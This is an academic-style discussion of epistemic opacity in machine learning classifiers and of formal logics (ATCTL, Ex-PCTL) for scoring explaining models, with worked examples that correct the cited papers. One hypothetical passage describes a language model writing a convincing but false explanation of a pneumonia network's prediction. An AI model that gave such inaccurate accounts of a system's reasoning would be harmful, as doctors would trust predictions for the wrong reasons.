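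To answer such questions, a scientist needs a structural causal model, which combines data with background hypotheses, usually drawn as a diagram. Here the diagram would show that severe illness affects the choice of machine but the machine does not affect the illness. A counterfactual question, such as whether a particular patient would have avoided pneumonia if vaccinated, requires even more information.

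Opacity of mechanisms means that users cannot tell from the system which entities and activities produce a phenomenon. Scientists often look for a mechanism by breaking the phenomenon into simpler activities and then finding the parts responsible for each.

Opacity of laws depends on what kind of law the scientist wants. Charles's law relates the volume of a gas to its temperature. Both are observable, so a learning system could easily find the law in a large enough set of measurements. Gauss's law relates electric charge to the electric field, which Facchini and Termine describe as an unobservable entity physicists introduced on theoretical grounds. They argue that scientists value laws like Gauss's more because they unify many observations in one representation of reality and suggest ways to control them.

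### Semantic opacity

A system is semantically opaque when users can't tell what its stored information means (content opacity) or can't make sense of the steps by which it uses that information (inferential opacity).

The rule "if the patient has a fever and a cough, order an X-ray" is semantically transparent to most people because its terms refer to familiar things and applying it is recognisable as reasoning. A neural network instead stores numerical parameters, whose only clear meaning is that they keep the prediction error low, and computes its outputs from them by arithmetic.

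Semantic opacity can remain even when an interpretation is available, because the user may lack the background to understand it or the interpretation may not suit the context. An account of the X-ray network in terms of image textures might help an engineer improve the network but be of no use to a doctor who thinks in terms of fluid and inflammation.

### One classifier and three users

Suppose a hospital buys the pneumonia network from a company. The table describes what is opaque to a patient, a doctor at the hospital and an engineer at the company.

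| Form | Patient | Doctor | Engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access, training sample | Does not know whether it includes people of the same age or background | Has only the company's summary | Has all the images but can't check each one |
| Access, engine and learned model | Knows only that a computer examined the X-ray | Knows the input, the output and the published error rates | Can inspect every level but can't survey all the parameters |
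| Link | Can't tell what caused the illness | Can't tell whether the score reflects the disease or the X-ray machine | Can't tell either, and may not know enough medicine to suspect a problem |
| Semantic, content | May not know what a probability of 0.6 means | Understands the output but not the values inside the network | Can read the values but doesn't know what they stand for |
| Semantic, inference | Receives no reasons | Can't compare the network's reasoning with a colleague's | Can repeat the arithmetic but can't restate it as a medical argument |

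The engineer has far more access to the network than the doctor does but understands little more about what its parameters mean. If the company published those parameters, outside engineers could inspect them, but this would hardly help the patient or the doctor directly. The doctor would benefit more from a test of the network on images from both machines.

These differences affect whether people use a system. Creel reports that doctors often don't use diagnostic systems that give no reasons, because they distrust them, even when the systems have been shown to reduce errors. Sullivan (2022) discusses a network that predicts conditions including schizophrenia and severe diabetes more accurately than competing models but is more opaque.

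In *Varieties of Transparency*, Andrada, Clowes and Smart distinguish seeing into a technology from seeing through it, as practised users do when they stop noticing the tool and attend only to the task. They also describe a kind of opacity in which a technology changes its users without their knowledge, as when people who always navigate by GPS lose some of their ability to find their way. A doctor who relies on the network might similarly become worse at reading X-rays without realising it. This does not fit well under access, link or semantic opacity, because it concerns the doctor's own skill rather than the inside of the network or pneumonia.

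### Whether the three forms are independent

Facchini and Termine claim that the three forms are logically independent, meaning that none is definable in terms of another, or necessary or sufficient for another. Yet they also say that access opacity can cause the other two forms and that semantic opacity can cause link opacity.

These claims are compatible as long as "cause" means "sometimes contribute to". Smoking causes lung cancer, although many smokers never develop it and some non-smokers do. To show that the forms are independent, it is enough to find a system with each form alone:

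- A research group publishes a well-supported causal model of a disease but keeps the patient records confidential. The training sample is opaque, while the model is readable and explains the disease.
- A hospital publishes a small decision tree with its data and code. Everyone can read the tree, but it contains only correlations, so it has link opacity alone.
- Engineers train a small, fully documented network to estimate the quantities in an accepted causal model of blood sugar. The values inside the network have no known meaning, but the causal model explains the phenomenon.

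These examples show that no form implies another. However, Facchini and Termine also write that semantic opacity causes link opacity "whenever" a user can't interpret the levels of the model that are relevant to understanding the phenomenon. This makes semantic opacity at those levels sufficient for link opacity, so the two forms are not independent there. The blood sugar network is not link opaque only because its users don't need to interpret its inner values to understand blood sugar. It would be more accurate to say that the three forms are independent in general, but semantic opacity implies link opacity when users have no source of understanding other than the learned model.

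Mann and colleagues leave link opacity out of their eight sources because they consider it a result of complexity combined with foreign representation. The small decision tree is a counterexample, because it is simple and uses familiar concepts but still gives no information about causes. They also suggest reducing link opacity by learning more about the phenomenon. This would leave the system unchanged, which suggests that the problem does not lie in its architecture alone. Greif argues more convincingly that inward and outward forms of opacity often occur together but that neither requires the other.

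The boundary between access and semantic opacity is less clear, because access to an element includes knowing its function in the system. An engineer who discovers that a group of neurons detects fluid in the lungs learns both the group's function and what its activity means. The distinction is clearest if "function" refers only to the group's part in the calculation, such as which later neurons it affects.

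Philosophers also disagree about whether opacity prevents understanding. *Digging deeper with deep learning?* discusses the common view that scientists can't come to understand a phenomenon through a model they don't understand. Sullivan denies that the model has to be simple or transparent. In her view, the greater obstacle is a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. On her account, doctors could learn from the pneumonia network if independent studies confirmed that the features it uses are signs of the disease.

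### Proposing a mechanism and displaying one

Facchini and Termine trace all three forms of link opacity to the inability of learning systems to go beyond observed data. They wrote in 2022 that such systems "do not possess imagination". They said the systems then available usually worked at the level of association and could not learn causal models because they could not form hypotheses beyond the data. They said the systems also could not form hypotheses that involve mechanisms or unobservable entities.

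As of 2026, this is no longer true of AI in general. A user can ask a large language model for a possible mechanism behind a disease and get a written answer that includes entities, activities and an order of events. It is harder to tell whether the proposal goes beyond the training data, which contain many published hypotheses. But a hypothesis need not be new or correct, and scientists can test the proposal as they would a colleague's suggestion.

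The claim still applies to many systems built for one prediction task. The pneumonia network outputs a probability and cannot express a hypothesis. Boge quotes a staff member of Foldit, an online protein-folding game, who wrote in January 2020 that AlphaFold had improved protein structure prediction but had not directly increased understanding of how a protein's sequence relates to its structure. A biologist can use a correctly predicted structure to form and test hypotheses, but the prediction does not itself explain why the protein folds as it does.

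Facchini and Termine also conclude that systems without imagination are link-opaque, but this doesn't follow, because a model can display a mechanism that the learning system didn't propose. A model displays a mechanism if its parts and their interactions correspond to those of the phenomenon, so that changing a part of the model shows what would happen if someone changed the corresponding part of the real thing. Scientists can build such a model by drawing the causal diagram themselves and using machine learning only to estimate the strength of each effect.

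Conversely, a system can offer an explanation for a prediction without revealing how the prediction was made. Suppose the hospital adds a language model that writes an explanation for each of the pneumonia network's predictions. For one patient, it writes that fluid in the air sacs made part of the lung appear white. This may describe pneumonia correctly, but it would be a false explanation of the prediction if the network had reacted to the portable machine. A doctor who took the text as evidence about the network would then trust the prediction for the wrong reason.

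Better hypotheses reduce link opacity only after scientists have tested them against the phenomenon. They don't reduce the semantic opacity of the language model that produced them, because its parameters are no easier to interpret than those of the pneumonia network.

### How far people can interpret a network

Interpretability research tries to reduce semantic opacity directly. Its prospects depend on what kind of foreign representation the network contains. Mann and colleagues distinguish familiar concepts, such as "tree", that the network stores in an unfamiliar way, spread over many numbers, from content that is itself unfamiliar. Research on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a network fail, suggests that some networks respond to subtle patterns that mean nothing to people.

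In the first case, researchers can look for a match between the network's internal patterns and human concepts. Mann and colleagues name saliency maps, network dissection and concept activation vectors as techniques for this. In the second case, no existing concept matches, so people would have to introduce a new one or, if that proved impossible, settle for an approximation.

A successful match reduces content opacity for one part of the network, but it does not show that the network uses the concept. A pattern that matches "fluid in the lung" could be present without affecting the output. Researchers who study large language models therefore often strengthen or suppress a pattern and observe whether the output changes as they would expect from its label. If suppressing the "fluid" pattern leaves the probability of pneumonia unchanged, the pattern probably doesn't matter for that prediction.

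Inferential opacity is harder to reduce, because that requires explaining how the concepts combine. A saliency map highlights the regions of an image that were decisive for a classification. If it highlights the lower left lung, the doctor knows where to look, but not which feature there was important or how the network weighed it against the rest of the image. LIME, which Creel discusses, fits a simple linear model to a classifier's behaviour near one input. It can list the factors that mattered for one patient, but the list may not apply to the next. Creel warns against treating transparency about individual predictions as a substitute for transparency about the whole model.

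Greif argues more generally that a computer's operations alone don't determine what a model represents, because the same basic operations can model very different phenomena and different sets of operations can compute the same function. The designer of a physical scale model chooses each part because it resembles part of the original, but no one chose the parameters of a neural network for their resemblance to anything. Researchers therefore have to propose an interpretation and test it.

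Interpretability has made content opacity a matter of degree. An engineer may be able to label some of a network's patterns and confirm by intervention that they matter, yet not know what the others mean. How much this helps depends on what the engineer wants to prove. One well-tested pattern might be enough to prove that the pneumonia network relies on the portable machine, but to prove that it relies only on signs of disease, the engineer would have to account for everything that affects the output.

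### What a formal method can address

Formal methods are most useful against access opacity, especially complexity. Model checking works on state-transition systems, the form in which engineers usually write design specifications. An algorithm can check a property in every state of a model, even when the model is too large for a person to survey. The engineer still doesn't know all the relevant elements but can find out whether the property holds.

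The hospital, for example, might want to treat at least 95% of patients with pneumonia. Suppose the network detects 90% of cases, and a doctor who reads the remaining X-rays finds half of the cases it missed. In a Markov chain of this procedure, the probability of treatment for a patient with pneumonia is

0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95,

so P≥0.95[F treated] holds in the state where such a patient arrives. The calculation treats the network as a single step with a known detection rate and does not depend on what happens inside it.

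The result depends on the detection rate being right. If the hospital replaces its X-ray machines and the network then detects only 70% of cases, the true value is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. The formula would still hold in the old Markov chain, because model checking tests the model and not the hospital. Link opacity makes such errors harder to foresee, since nobody knows which changes in the world will affect the network. Formal causal reasoning can derive the consequences of an intervention from a causal diagram, but only evidence about the disease can show that the diagram is correct.

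Semantic opacity limits what a formula can express. The labels "pneumonia" and "treated" are meaningful because people decide which states they apply to. A model checker takes these labels as given and can't determine what an unlabelled pattern in a network means. The checker can help test a proposed meaning, for example by checking whether the output always rises when the "fluid" pattern becomes stronger. Logicians can also compare the network with a simpler model that explains it, or represent the user's knowledge in the logic.

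Formal methods mostly can't address other sources of opacity. A model checker can't recover training data that a company withholds, although a law might force the company to disclose them. A proof also does little for patients who can't read the formula, unless someone they trust explains what the proof guarantees. On a large system, a model checker carries out far more steps than engineers could repeat by hand, so even they generally have to trust it, and the check is also opaque by Humphreys's definition.

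## A logic of accuracy and trustworthiness for explaining models

A simpler model that imitates an opaque system can make that system easier to understand. A hospital that can't interpret its pneumonia network could train a small decision tree to reproduce the network's answers, and doctors could read the tree instead. The tree is an explaining model, and the network is its target system. Termine distinguishes global explaining models, which imitate the target on all inputs, from local ones, which imitate it only on inputs close to a particular case. Both kinds learn from examples of the target's inputs and outputs.

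Doctors who read the tree learn something about the network only if the two are alike in the right respects. *Modelling Accuracy and Trustworthiness of Explaining Agents* (Termine, Primiero and D'Asaro, 2021) proposes a logic for stating and checking this similarity, called ATCTL ("Computational Tree Logic for Accuracy and Trustworthiness"). It extends PCTL with operators that compare an explaining model with its target.

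### Beyond agreement of outputs

Developers usually judge explaining models by their fidelity, which is how often their outputs match the target's. They measure it by running both systems on the same inputs. If the tree and the network agree on 950 of 1,000 X-rays, the measured fidelity is 0.95.

Termine names two weaknesses of this measure. First, its reliability depends on the number of runs. If the 1,000 X-rays are a random sample, the true rate of agreement could easily be anywhere between about 0.936 and 0.964. Second, fidelity covers only inputs and outputs. Suppose the network reacts to the portable X-ray machine and the tree reacts to fluid in the lungs. If the same patients have both features, the two systems will agree on almost every image, but doctors who read the tree will misunderstand how the network works.

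Termine and colleagues accept fidelity as a measure of observable behaviour but consider it less suitable for checking abstract properties, such as those that PCTL formulas express. They therefore compare the states that the two systems are certain to reach.

### Two Markov chains over the same states

In ATCTL, the target system M and every explaining model e are Markov chains over the same finite set of states S. Each has its own transition matrix and labels, so a state may have the label p in one model but not in another. Engineers who know the target's algorithm can derive its chain by abstraction. For a full black box, they would have to estimate the chain from many observations.

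An engineer who has the target's chain can check any PCTL formula on it directly. ATCTL is instead for checking whether a model that people can read gives them a correct understanding of one they can't.

The requirement that both models share their states is hard to meet, because a decision tree and a neural network have few internal steps in common. Termine acknowledges that explaining models typically resemble their targets only in how they map inputs to outputs, and differ considerably in design. The shared states must therefore describe something both systems have, such as the patient's profile and the prediction. But then ATCTL can't reveal that the network reacts to the machine and the tree to fluid, unless the engineer has included both features in the states. The main advantages of ATCTL over fidelity are that it checks every modelled state instead of a sample and can compare behaviour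 over many steps.

The language keeps the PCTL formulas φ about states and ψ about runs, including "until" with a deadline, and adds six operators:

ε ::= A(e)⋈h φ | CA(Γ)⋈h φ | DA(Γ)⋈h φ | T(e)⋈h φ | CT(Γ)⋈h φ | DT(Γ)⋈h φ

h is a number between 0 and 1, and Γ is a group of explaining models. A(e)≥0.75 φ means that e has a degree of accuracy of at least 0.75 for the property φ. T expresses degrees of trustworthiness in the same way, and the prefixes C and D mark "common" and "distributed" degrees for groups.

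The new operators can contain PCTL formulas but not each other, and the grammar can't join them with "not" or "and". So an engineer can't write a single formula meaning "e is both accurate and trustworthy for φ" or "e remains accurate at every step", and has to check the operators separately and compare the sets of states where they hold.

### Accuracy and trustworthiness as overlaps

A model surely reaches state s′ from state s if the hitting probability of s′ from s is 1. The starting state itself always counts as surely reached. For each model i, the states that matter are those that it surely reaches from s and that satisfy φ in that model:

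Φᵢ(s) = Satᵢ(φ) ∩ Reachᵢ(s).

The degree of accuracy is the Jaccard index of the target's set and the explaining model's set, meaning the size of their intersection divided by the size of their union:

accuracy = |Φ_M(s) ∩ Φ_e(s)| / |Φ_M(s) ∪ Φ_e(s)|.

The degree of trustworthiness divides the same intersection by the size of the explaining model's set alone:

trustworthiness = |Φ_M(s) ∩ Φ_e(s)| / |Φ_e(s)|.

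Suppose the target surely reaches four states with the property, the explaining model surely reaches five, and three states are in both sets. The union has six states, so accuracy is 3/6 = 0.5 and trustworthiness is 3/5 = 0.6.

These fractions are undefined when the denominator is zero. By convention, accuracy is then 1 and trustworthiness is 0.

The union always contains the explaining model's set, so unless both sets are empty, accuracy can't exceed trustworthiness, and an explaining model that passes a threshold for accuracy also passes the same threshold for trustworthiness. A separate check of trustworthiness is worthwhile mainly if its threshold is higher, or if the engineer doesn't mind that the explaining model omits some of the target's states. For example, if the target surely reaches ten states with the property and the explaining model surely reaches one of them and no others,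 the explaining model's trustworthiness is 1 and its accuracy is 0.1.

### The algorithm and its cost

The algorithm first finds the states that satisfy φ in each model, using the usual PCTL procedure. For a given starting state, it computes the hitting probability of each of these states and keeps those whose probability is 1. It then calculates the degree from the resulting sets and compares it with h. Repeating this for every starting state gives the set of states where the ATCTL formula holds.

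Termine and colleagues state that the total computation required is polynomial in the number of states and the number of explaining models. It is in fact linear in the number of explaining models, since each additional one requires repeating the same calculations.

One system of equations gives the probability of hitting a given state from every starting state, so 32 systems are enough for two 16-state models. Computing each probability separately would take up to 16 × 16 × 2 = 512 calculations. The algorithm could also avoid arithmetic at this stage by using the search that PCTL model checkers use to find probabilities of exactly 1.

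As with PCTL, the main obstacle is the number of states. If a state records n yes-or-no features of a patient, there are 2ⁿ possible states. Four features give 16 states, and thirty give over a billion. A chest X-ray has far more than thirty pixels, so the hospital would have to describe its images by a few selected features before using the algorithm.

### The schizophrenia classifier

Termine and colleagues illustrate the logic with a probabilistic decision tree that predicts schizophrenia from a patient's gender, genetic disposition and related psychiatric disorders. Here the decision tree is the target, and the explaining model could be a set of rules. Both are chains with 16 states, numbered 0 to 15, and both use the same labels. The patient in question is a man with a genetic disposition and a related disorder, whose profile corresponds to state 0. The label p stands for schizophrenia,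 and only state 12 carries it. (The printed text gives state 12 the label m, for "male", but state 0 also has that label, so p must be meant.)

The requirement is A(e)≥0.75 P=1[F p], evaluated in state 0. The inner formula means that the model eventually predicts schizophrenia with probability 1.

The two chains differ only in what happens in states 2 and 6. The table gives the transitions needed for the calculation.

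| State | Next states in the target | Next states in the explaining model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1, 2, 3 (0.25 each) | The same |
| 2 | 6 (1) | 2 (0.5), 6 (0.5) |
| 6 | 11 (0.5), 12 (0.5) | 2 (0.5), 11 (0.25), 12 (0.25) |
| 11 | 11 (0.5), 12 (0.5) | The same |
| 12 | 6 (0.5), 12 (0.5) | The same |

With probability 1, a run eventually leaves state 0, and it is equally likely to go to state 1, 2 or 3. In the target, a run that goes to state 2 continues to state 6 and from then on moves among states 6, 11 and 12. Runs that go to state 1 or 3 take other routes but end up in the same three states. The target therefore visits its starting state 0 and states 6, 11 and 12 with probability 1, but visits state 2 with probability only 1/3.

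In the explaining model, state 6 can lead back to state 2. States 2, 6, 11 and 12 now form the group that runs can't leave, so the explaining model surely reaches state 2 as well.

State 12 belongs to the final group in both models, and every state leads to that group, so P=1[F p] is true in all 16 states of both. The two sets are

Φ_M(0) = {0, 6, 11, 12} and Φ_e(0) = {0, 2, 6, 11, 12}.

The two sets share four states, and their union has five, so accuracy is 4/5 = 0.8. Trustworthiness is also 0.8, because the explaining model's set contains all of the target's. Termine and colleagues report that the explaining model meets the requirement but do not give the value. The calculation here confirms their result. The requirement also holds from every other starting state, but only just from states 6, 11 and 12, where accuracy is exactly 0.75.

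However, this value has little to do with schizophrenia. Since P=1[F p] is true in every state, it excludes no state from either set, and the formula "true" would give the same 0.8. For the property p itself, both sets contain only state 12, so accuracy and trustworthiness are 1.

Despite this perfect score for p, the two models behave very differently. In the long run, the target spends half its time in state 12, while the explaining model spends two sevenths (about 29%). The probability of reaching state 12 from state 6 within two steps is 0.75 in the target and 0.375 in the explaining model.

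The example also represents a classifier in an unusual way. At each step in state 12, the target has an even chance of returning to state 6, where p is false. It therefore repeatedly makes and withdraws its prediction, whereas a real classifier would give an answer and stop.

### Likely events and empty sets

The definitions count only states that a model reaches with probability 1, so they can miss very large differences between models. Suppose a target moves from its starting state to a state labelled p with probability 0.99, and otherwise to a state without the label. It then stays where it is forever. Its explaining model has the same states and labels but reaches the p-state with probability 0.01. If someone ran the two models independently, they would end in the same state in only

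0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0198,

or about 2%, of cases. Fidelity would therefore show at once that the explaining model is useless.

The degree of accuracy for p, however, is 1 by convention, because both sets are empty. Neither model surely reaches the p-state, and the starting state doesn't carry the label. Trustworthiness is 0 by the other convention.

The engineer can detect the difference with another formula, P≥0.9[F p]. It is true in the target's starting state, where the probability of F p is 0.99, and false in the explaining model's. Each model surely reaches its own starting state, so the target's set contains the target's starting state, while the explaining model's set is empty.

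| Property | Target's set | Explaining model's set | Accuracy | Trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | Empty | Empty | 1 | 0 |
| P≥0.9[F p] | Starting state | Empty | 0 | 0 |
| P≥0.005[F p] | Starting state | Starting state | 1 | 1 |

The formula separates the models if its threshold is above 0.01 and at most 0.99, so the engineer needs some idea of the probabilities before choosing the threshold. The resulting accuracy is also either 0 or 1, with nothing in between. With a threshold of 0.9, an explaining model that reached the p-state with probability 0.89 would get an accuracy of 0, like the one with 0.01, while a model with 0.90 would get 1.

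A model can be certain to satisfy a property without being certain to reach any particular state. Suppose the target always predicts schizophrenia but ends in one of two p-states, each with probability 0.5, while the explaining model always ends in one of two states without the label. Neither model is certain to reach any particular p-state, and accuracy for p is again 1. The formula P=1[F p] reveals the disagreement because it is true in the target's starting state and false in the explaining model's. Putting a label inside a probability operator is therefore safer than using it on its own.

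Neither convention for an empty set works well for trustworthiness. If the value is 0, an explaining model gets the worst possible score for "failure" when it correctly shows that the target never fails. Termine's thesis changes the value to 1, which solves this problem, but the explaining model with probability 0.01 would then be fully trustworthy for p and also for P≥0.9[F p], which is true of the target and false of the explaining model. Leaving the degree undefined in such cases, or reporting it with the sizes of the two sets, would be more informative.

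Certainty also makes the degrees sensitive to tiny probabilities. Suppose the target in the schizophrenia classifier could also move from state 12 to state 13 with probability one in a million. State 13 leads back to state 12, so the target would keep returning to state 12 forever and would surely visit state 13 at some point. Its set would become {0, 6, 11, 12, 13}, accuracy would fall to 4/6 (about 0.67), and the explaining model would fail the requirement. An engineer who estimated the chain from observations might never see this transition.

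For plain labels, by contrast, the exact probabilities don't matter as long as the same transitions remain possible. Lowering a probability from 0.5 to 0.001 can greatly change how often a system makes a prediction without affecting either degree.

### Two directions of trustworthiness

Termine and colleagues first describe an explaining model as trustworthy if people can explain its behaviour too. Their formal definition doesn't address this and is closer to their second description, in which trustworthiness is the probability that the target will eventually reach a state with the property, provided that the explaining model surely does.

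The formula does not compute this probability either. Suppose the explaining model surely reaches the p-state, and the target reaches it with probability 0.99. According to the description, trustworthiness for p should be 0.99. But the target does not surely reach the p-state, so its set is empty and the formula gives 0/1 = 0.

Termine's thesis keeps the formula but reverses the informal account, so that an explanation of a behaviour is trustworthy if the explaining model is likely to show that behaviour given that the target shows it. This would require dividing the intersection by the size of the target's set. The two versions differ in the same way as precision and recall in machine learning. Precision is the share of a system's positive answers that are right, and recall is the share of actual positive cases that it finds.

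Suppose the target surely reaches ten states with some property. A terse explaining model surely reaches one of them and no others. A broad explaining model surely reaches all ten, plus ten that the target doesn't surely reach.

| Explaining model | Trustworthiness by the formula | Trustworthiness in the reverse direction | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terse | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Broad | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

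If T is the value from the formula and R is the value in the reverse direction, and neither is 0, then

1/accuracy = 1/T + 1/R − 1.

Accuracy is therefore high only if both R and T are high. In the schizophrenia example, R is 1 and T is 0.8, so accuracy is 0.8.

The direction in the formula is better for a doctor who wants to rely on what the explaining model shows, because it measures how much of that is true of the target. An inspector looking for dangerous behaviour in the target needs the reverse direction. The terse model would get the maximum trustworthiness score under the formula but would hide nine of the ten states from the inspector.

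### Counting states as equally likely

The ratio in the definition of trustworthiness comes from COGWED, a logic of degrees of belief. In COGWED, an agent considers all the states that it can't tell apart from the actual one, and its degree of belief in φ is the share of these states in which φ is true (Chen, Primiero and colleagues, 2016, *A computationally grounded, weighted doxastic logic*). A degree of 1 is the same as knowledge.

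The two-job device shows how a degree of belief differs from a probability. After signal a, the observer can't distinguish sec-a from ord-a, so counting states gives a degree of belief of 1/2 in the secret for both the original device and the modified one. The actual probability of the secret is about 0.44 in the original and 0.998 in the modified device.

Chen and colleagues justify counting with the principle of indifference, under which someone with no information about the probabilities should treat all possibilities as equally likely. The principle suits their case study, a simplified model of the Air France flight 447 accident, in which the pilots don't know how often each component fails. The model contains five states in which the aircraft is stalling but the pilot's degree of belief in a stall is below 1.5%. In these states the speed sensor is faulty, and the stall warning is silent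 because the speed is very low.

This justification doesn't apply to ATCTL. The transition probabilities are part of the model, so there is no ignorance about them to justify indifference. A single run from the starting state also visits, with probability 1, every state that the model surely reaches, so the states are not rival possibilities.

Counting states also makes the result depend on how finely the engineer describes the system, even if the system itself doesn't change. Suppose the engineer of the schizophrenia classifier replaced state 2 with ten states that a run passes through one after another. The explaining model would then surely reach 14 states, but the target would surely reach only four of them, so accuracy would fall from 0.8 to 4/14, or about 0.29. Dividing state 11 this way instead would raise accuracy to 13/14, or about 0.93.

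Chen and colleagues also offer a second version of COGWED that uses the transition probabilities. It gives each state the weight

(1 − β) · Σ βⁿ · πₙ(s), summed over n = 0, 1, 2, …,

where πₙ(s) is the probability of being in state s after n steps. The number β is at least 0 and less than 1, and a higher β gives more weight to later steps. In their example, a working machine breaks down with probability 0.1 at each step, and an agent can't see whether it has. Counting states gives a degree of belief of 1/2 that the machine is broken. The weighted version gives 0.1β/(1 − 0.9β), which is about 0.09 for β = 0.5 and 0.47 for β = 0.9.

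ATCTL uses only the counting version. The weighted version would have distinguished the target, which reaches the p-state with probability 0.99, from the explaining model, which reaches it with probability 0.01, without a specially chosen formula. For β = 0.9, the p-state has a weight of 0.891 in the target and 0.009 in the explaining model. The engineer would have to choose β instead of a special formula, but a poor choice would do less harm because the weights differ by a factor of 99 for any β above 0.

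Another option is to compare output probabilities directly. Ceragioli and Primiero (2025), in *Trustworthiness Preservation by Copies of Machine Learning Systems*, study systems that receive a description of a person and return probabilities, such as the probability that the person gets a loan. They treat a system as a copy of another if it has the same learning algorithm but different training data, or the same data but a different algorithm. They grade copies as justifiably, equally, weakly or almost trustworthy, according to how many outputs the copy preserves and how similar the outputs are. This comparison would detect a change from 0.99 to 0.01, but it again judges a model by its outputs, the approach ATCTL was meant to improve on.

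### Groups of explaining models

A hospital might use several explaining models for the same network, each covering different patients. For a group, ATCTL combines the members' sets and compares the result with the target's set. Common accuracy and common trustworthiness use the union of the members' sets, and the distributed versions use the intersection. (In the printed formula for distributed trustworthiness, one union sign should be an intersection sign.)

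Termine and colleagues define these operators by analogy with common and distributed knowledge. A group has distributed knowledge of a fact if its members would know it after pooling their information. Logicians compute this with an intersection, because pooling leaves only the possibilities that no member can rule out. "Everybody knows" corresponds to a union, because it is false if even one member can't rule out a possibility in which the fact is false. Common knowledge requires that everybody knows the fact, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on without end. To express this, Chen and colleagues follow chains of any length through the union.

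ATCTL has no counterpart to these chains, so its common degrees are closer to "everybody knows" than to common knowledge. Its sets contain states that a model surely reaches, and adding a state can raise or lower the degree. In epistemic logic, the sets instead contain possibilities that an agent can't exclude, so a smaller set always means at least as much knowledge.

Two small cases show the consequences. The numbers in braces are the states with the property that each model surely reaches.

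| Target | First model | Second model | Accuracy of each model | Common accuracy | Distributed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} | {1} | {2} | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| {1} | {1, 2} | {1, 3} | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1 |

In the first case, each explaining model covers half of what the target does, and the union covers all of it. In the second, each model adds a mistake of its own, and the intersection removes both mistakes. Either group degree can therefore be higher than the other. The order is fixed for knowledge, because each member knows whatever is common knowledge in the group, and the group has distributed knowledge of whatever any member knows.

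The common degree can be thought of as a score for everything that at least one explaining model shows, and the distributed degree as a score for what all of them show. The common degree suits a collection of local explaining models better, while the distributed degree is better for several global models built independently as checks on each other.

In *Graded Distributed Belief*, Lorini and Rozplokhas (2025) use "distributed" in a sense closer to the usual one. They merge the explicit beliefs of a group's members and compute from the result how strongly the group believes a statement. The merged beliefs can support a conclusion that no member could reach alone, whereas an intersection in ATCTL can only remove states that some member had included.

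## Adding the user to the logic

ATCTL compares a target with an explaining model, but its formulas do not refer to the person who reads the explanation. A decision tree has the same degree of accuracy for a doctor who can follow it as for a patient who can't. Epistemic opacity depends on the user, so a logic that expresses it has to represent users as well.

### Users in Ex-PCTL

In his thesis, Termine develops ATCTL into the logic Ex-PCTL (Explanatory PCTL). Its three kinds of agent are targets, explaining models and users. The targets and explaining models are again Markov chains over the same states. They represent only the functional and design specifications of the learned model, so the logic leaves out the training sample and the program code.

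Each user u has an accessibility relation, which links each state s to the states that u can "get epistemic access" to from s. Call this set Accᵤ(s). The degree of transparency of a model i for a property φ is the share of the states with the property that the user can access:

transparency = |Satᵢ(φ) ∩ Accᵤ(s)| / |Satᵢ(φ)|.

If ten states satisfy φ and the user has access to four of them, transparency is 0.4. If no state satisfies φ, transparency is 1 by convention.

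The formulas for accuracy and trustworthiness are the same as in ATCTL, except that trustworthiness is now 1 when the explaining model surely reaches no state with the property. Termine and colleagues had set it to 0 in that case.

Ex-PCTL combines the three degrees into explanatory power. Each user has weights x, y and z, which add up to 1 and express how much transparency, accuracy and trustworthiness matter to that user. Explanatory power is 0 if the explaining model is no more transparent to the user than the target. Otherwise it is

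x · (transparency of explaining model − transparency of target) + y · accuracy + z · trustworthiness.

The algorithm finds the states that satisfy φ in each model, checks which of them the user can access, and computes the three degrees. This takes time polynomial in the number of states. However, the printed algorithm multiplies the three weighted terms, and an implementation should add them, as the definition does. Since the weights add up to 1 and no degree exceeds 1, the product can't exceed 1/27, or about 0.04, so no model would reach a useful threshold.

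### What access to a state means

The accessibility relation in Ex-PCTL makes sense only as a list of states that the user can inspect, because more links mean more transparency. In epistemic logic, the relation normally links states that an agent can't tell apart, so adding links reduces the agent's knowledge. If Ex-PCTL used that relation, an observer of the two-job device who sees no display and can't distinguish any of the seven states would have access to all three secret states, and the device would count as fully transparent to that observer.

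The definitions for groups don't fit this reading. Termine models them on common and distributed knowledge, so distributed transparency counts only the states that every member can access. If a doctor can inspect states 1 and 2 and an engineer can inspect states 2 and 3, together they can inspect all three, but distributed transparency counts only state 2.

A more serious problem is that each user has the same relation for every model. The target and the explaining model share their states, so their transparency can differ only if φ holds in different states in the two models. If φ holds in the same states in both, the explaining model has an explanatory power of 0, however easy it is to read. Giving each user a separate relation for each model would solve this. A doctor could then have access to a state of the decision tree but not to the same state of the network.

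### The schizophrenia classifier with a physician

Termine's example reuses the transition probabilities of the schizophrenia classifier but changes the labels. States 9, 10, 14 and 15 are now labelled p, for schizophrenia, and the patient's profile corresponds to state 4. The user is a physician with access to 11 of the 16 states and with weights of 0.1 for transparency, 0.5 for accuracy and 0.4 for trustworthiness. The explanatory power for the property P=1[F p] must be at least 0.4.

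According to Termine, 8 states of the target and all 16 states of the explaining model satisfy this property. The physician has access to 3 of the 8 and 11 of the 16, so transparency is 0.375 for the target and 0.6875 for the explaining model. With an accuracy of 3/7 and a trustworthiness of 0.5, explanatory power is

0.1 × 0.3125 + 0.5 × 3/7 + 0.4 × 0.5 ≈ 0.446,

and the explaining model meets the requirement.

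The printed tables do not support this result. In the explaining model, a run that enters state 6 then visits only states 2, 6, 11 and 12, none of which is labelled p. The property therefore fails in state 6, and working through the other states gives the same eight states as in the target. Accuracy and trustworthiness are then both 1. Because the explaining model matches the target exactly on this property, both models have a transparency of 0.375, so explanatory power under the definition is 0.

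### Empty sets again

The changed convention does not remove ATCTL's problem with empty sets, and it allows explanatory power to reward a model for denying the behaviour it should explain. Suppose the physician receives an explaining model in which no state carries p. No state satisfies P=1[F p], so transparency and trustworthiness are both 1 by convention. Accuracy is 0, because the target surely reaches three states with the property. Explanatory power is

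0.1 × (1 − 0.375) + 0.5 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4625.

This model passes the threshold of 0.4, while the perfect imitation gets 0. Under ATCTL's convention for trustworthiness, its value would have been 0.0625. An engineer who uses explanatory power should therefore also require a minimum accuracy.

### Justification for input, procedure and output

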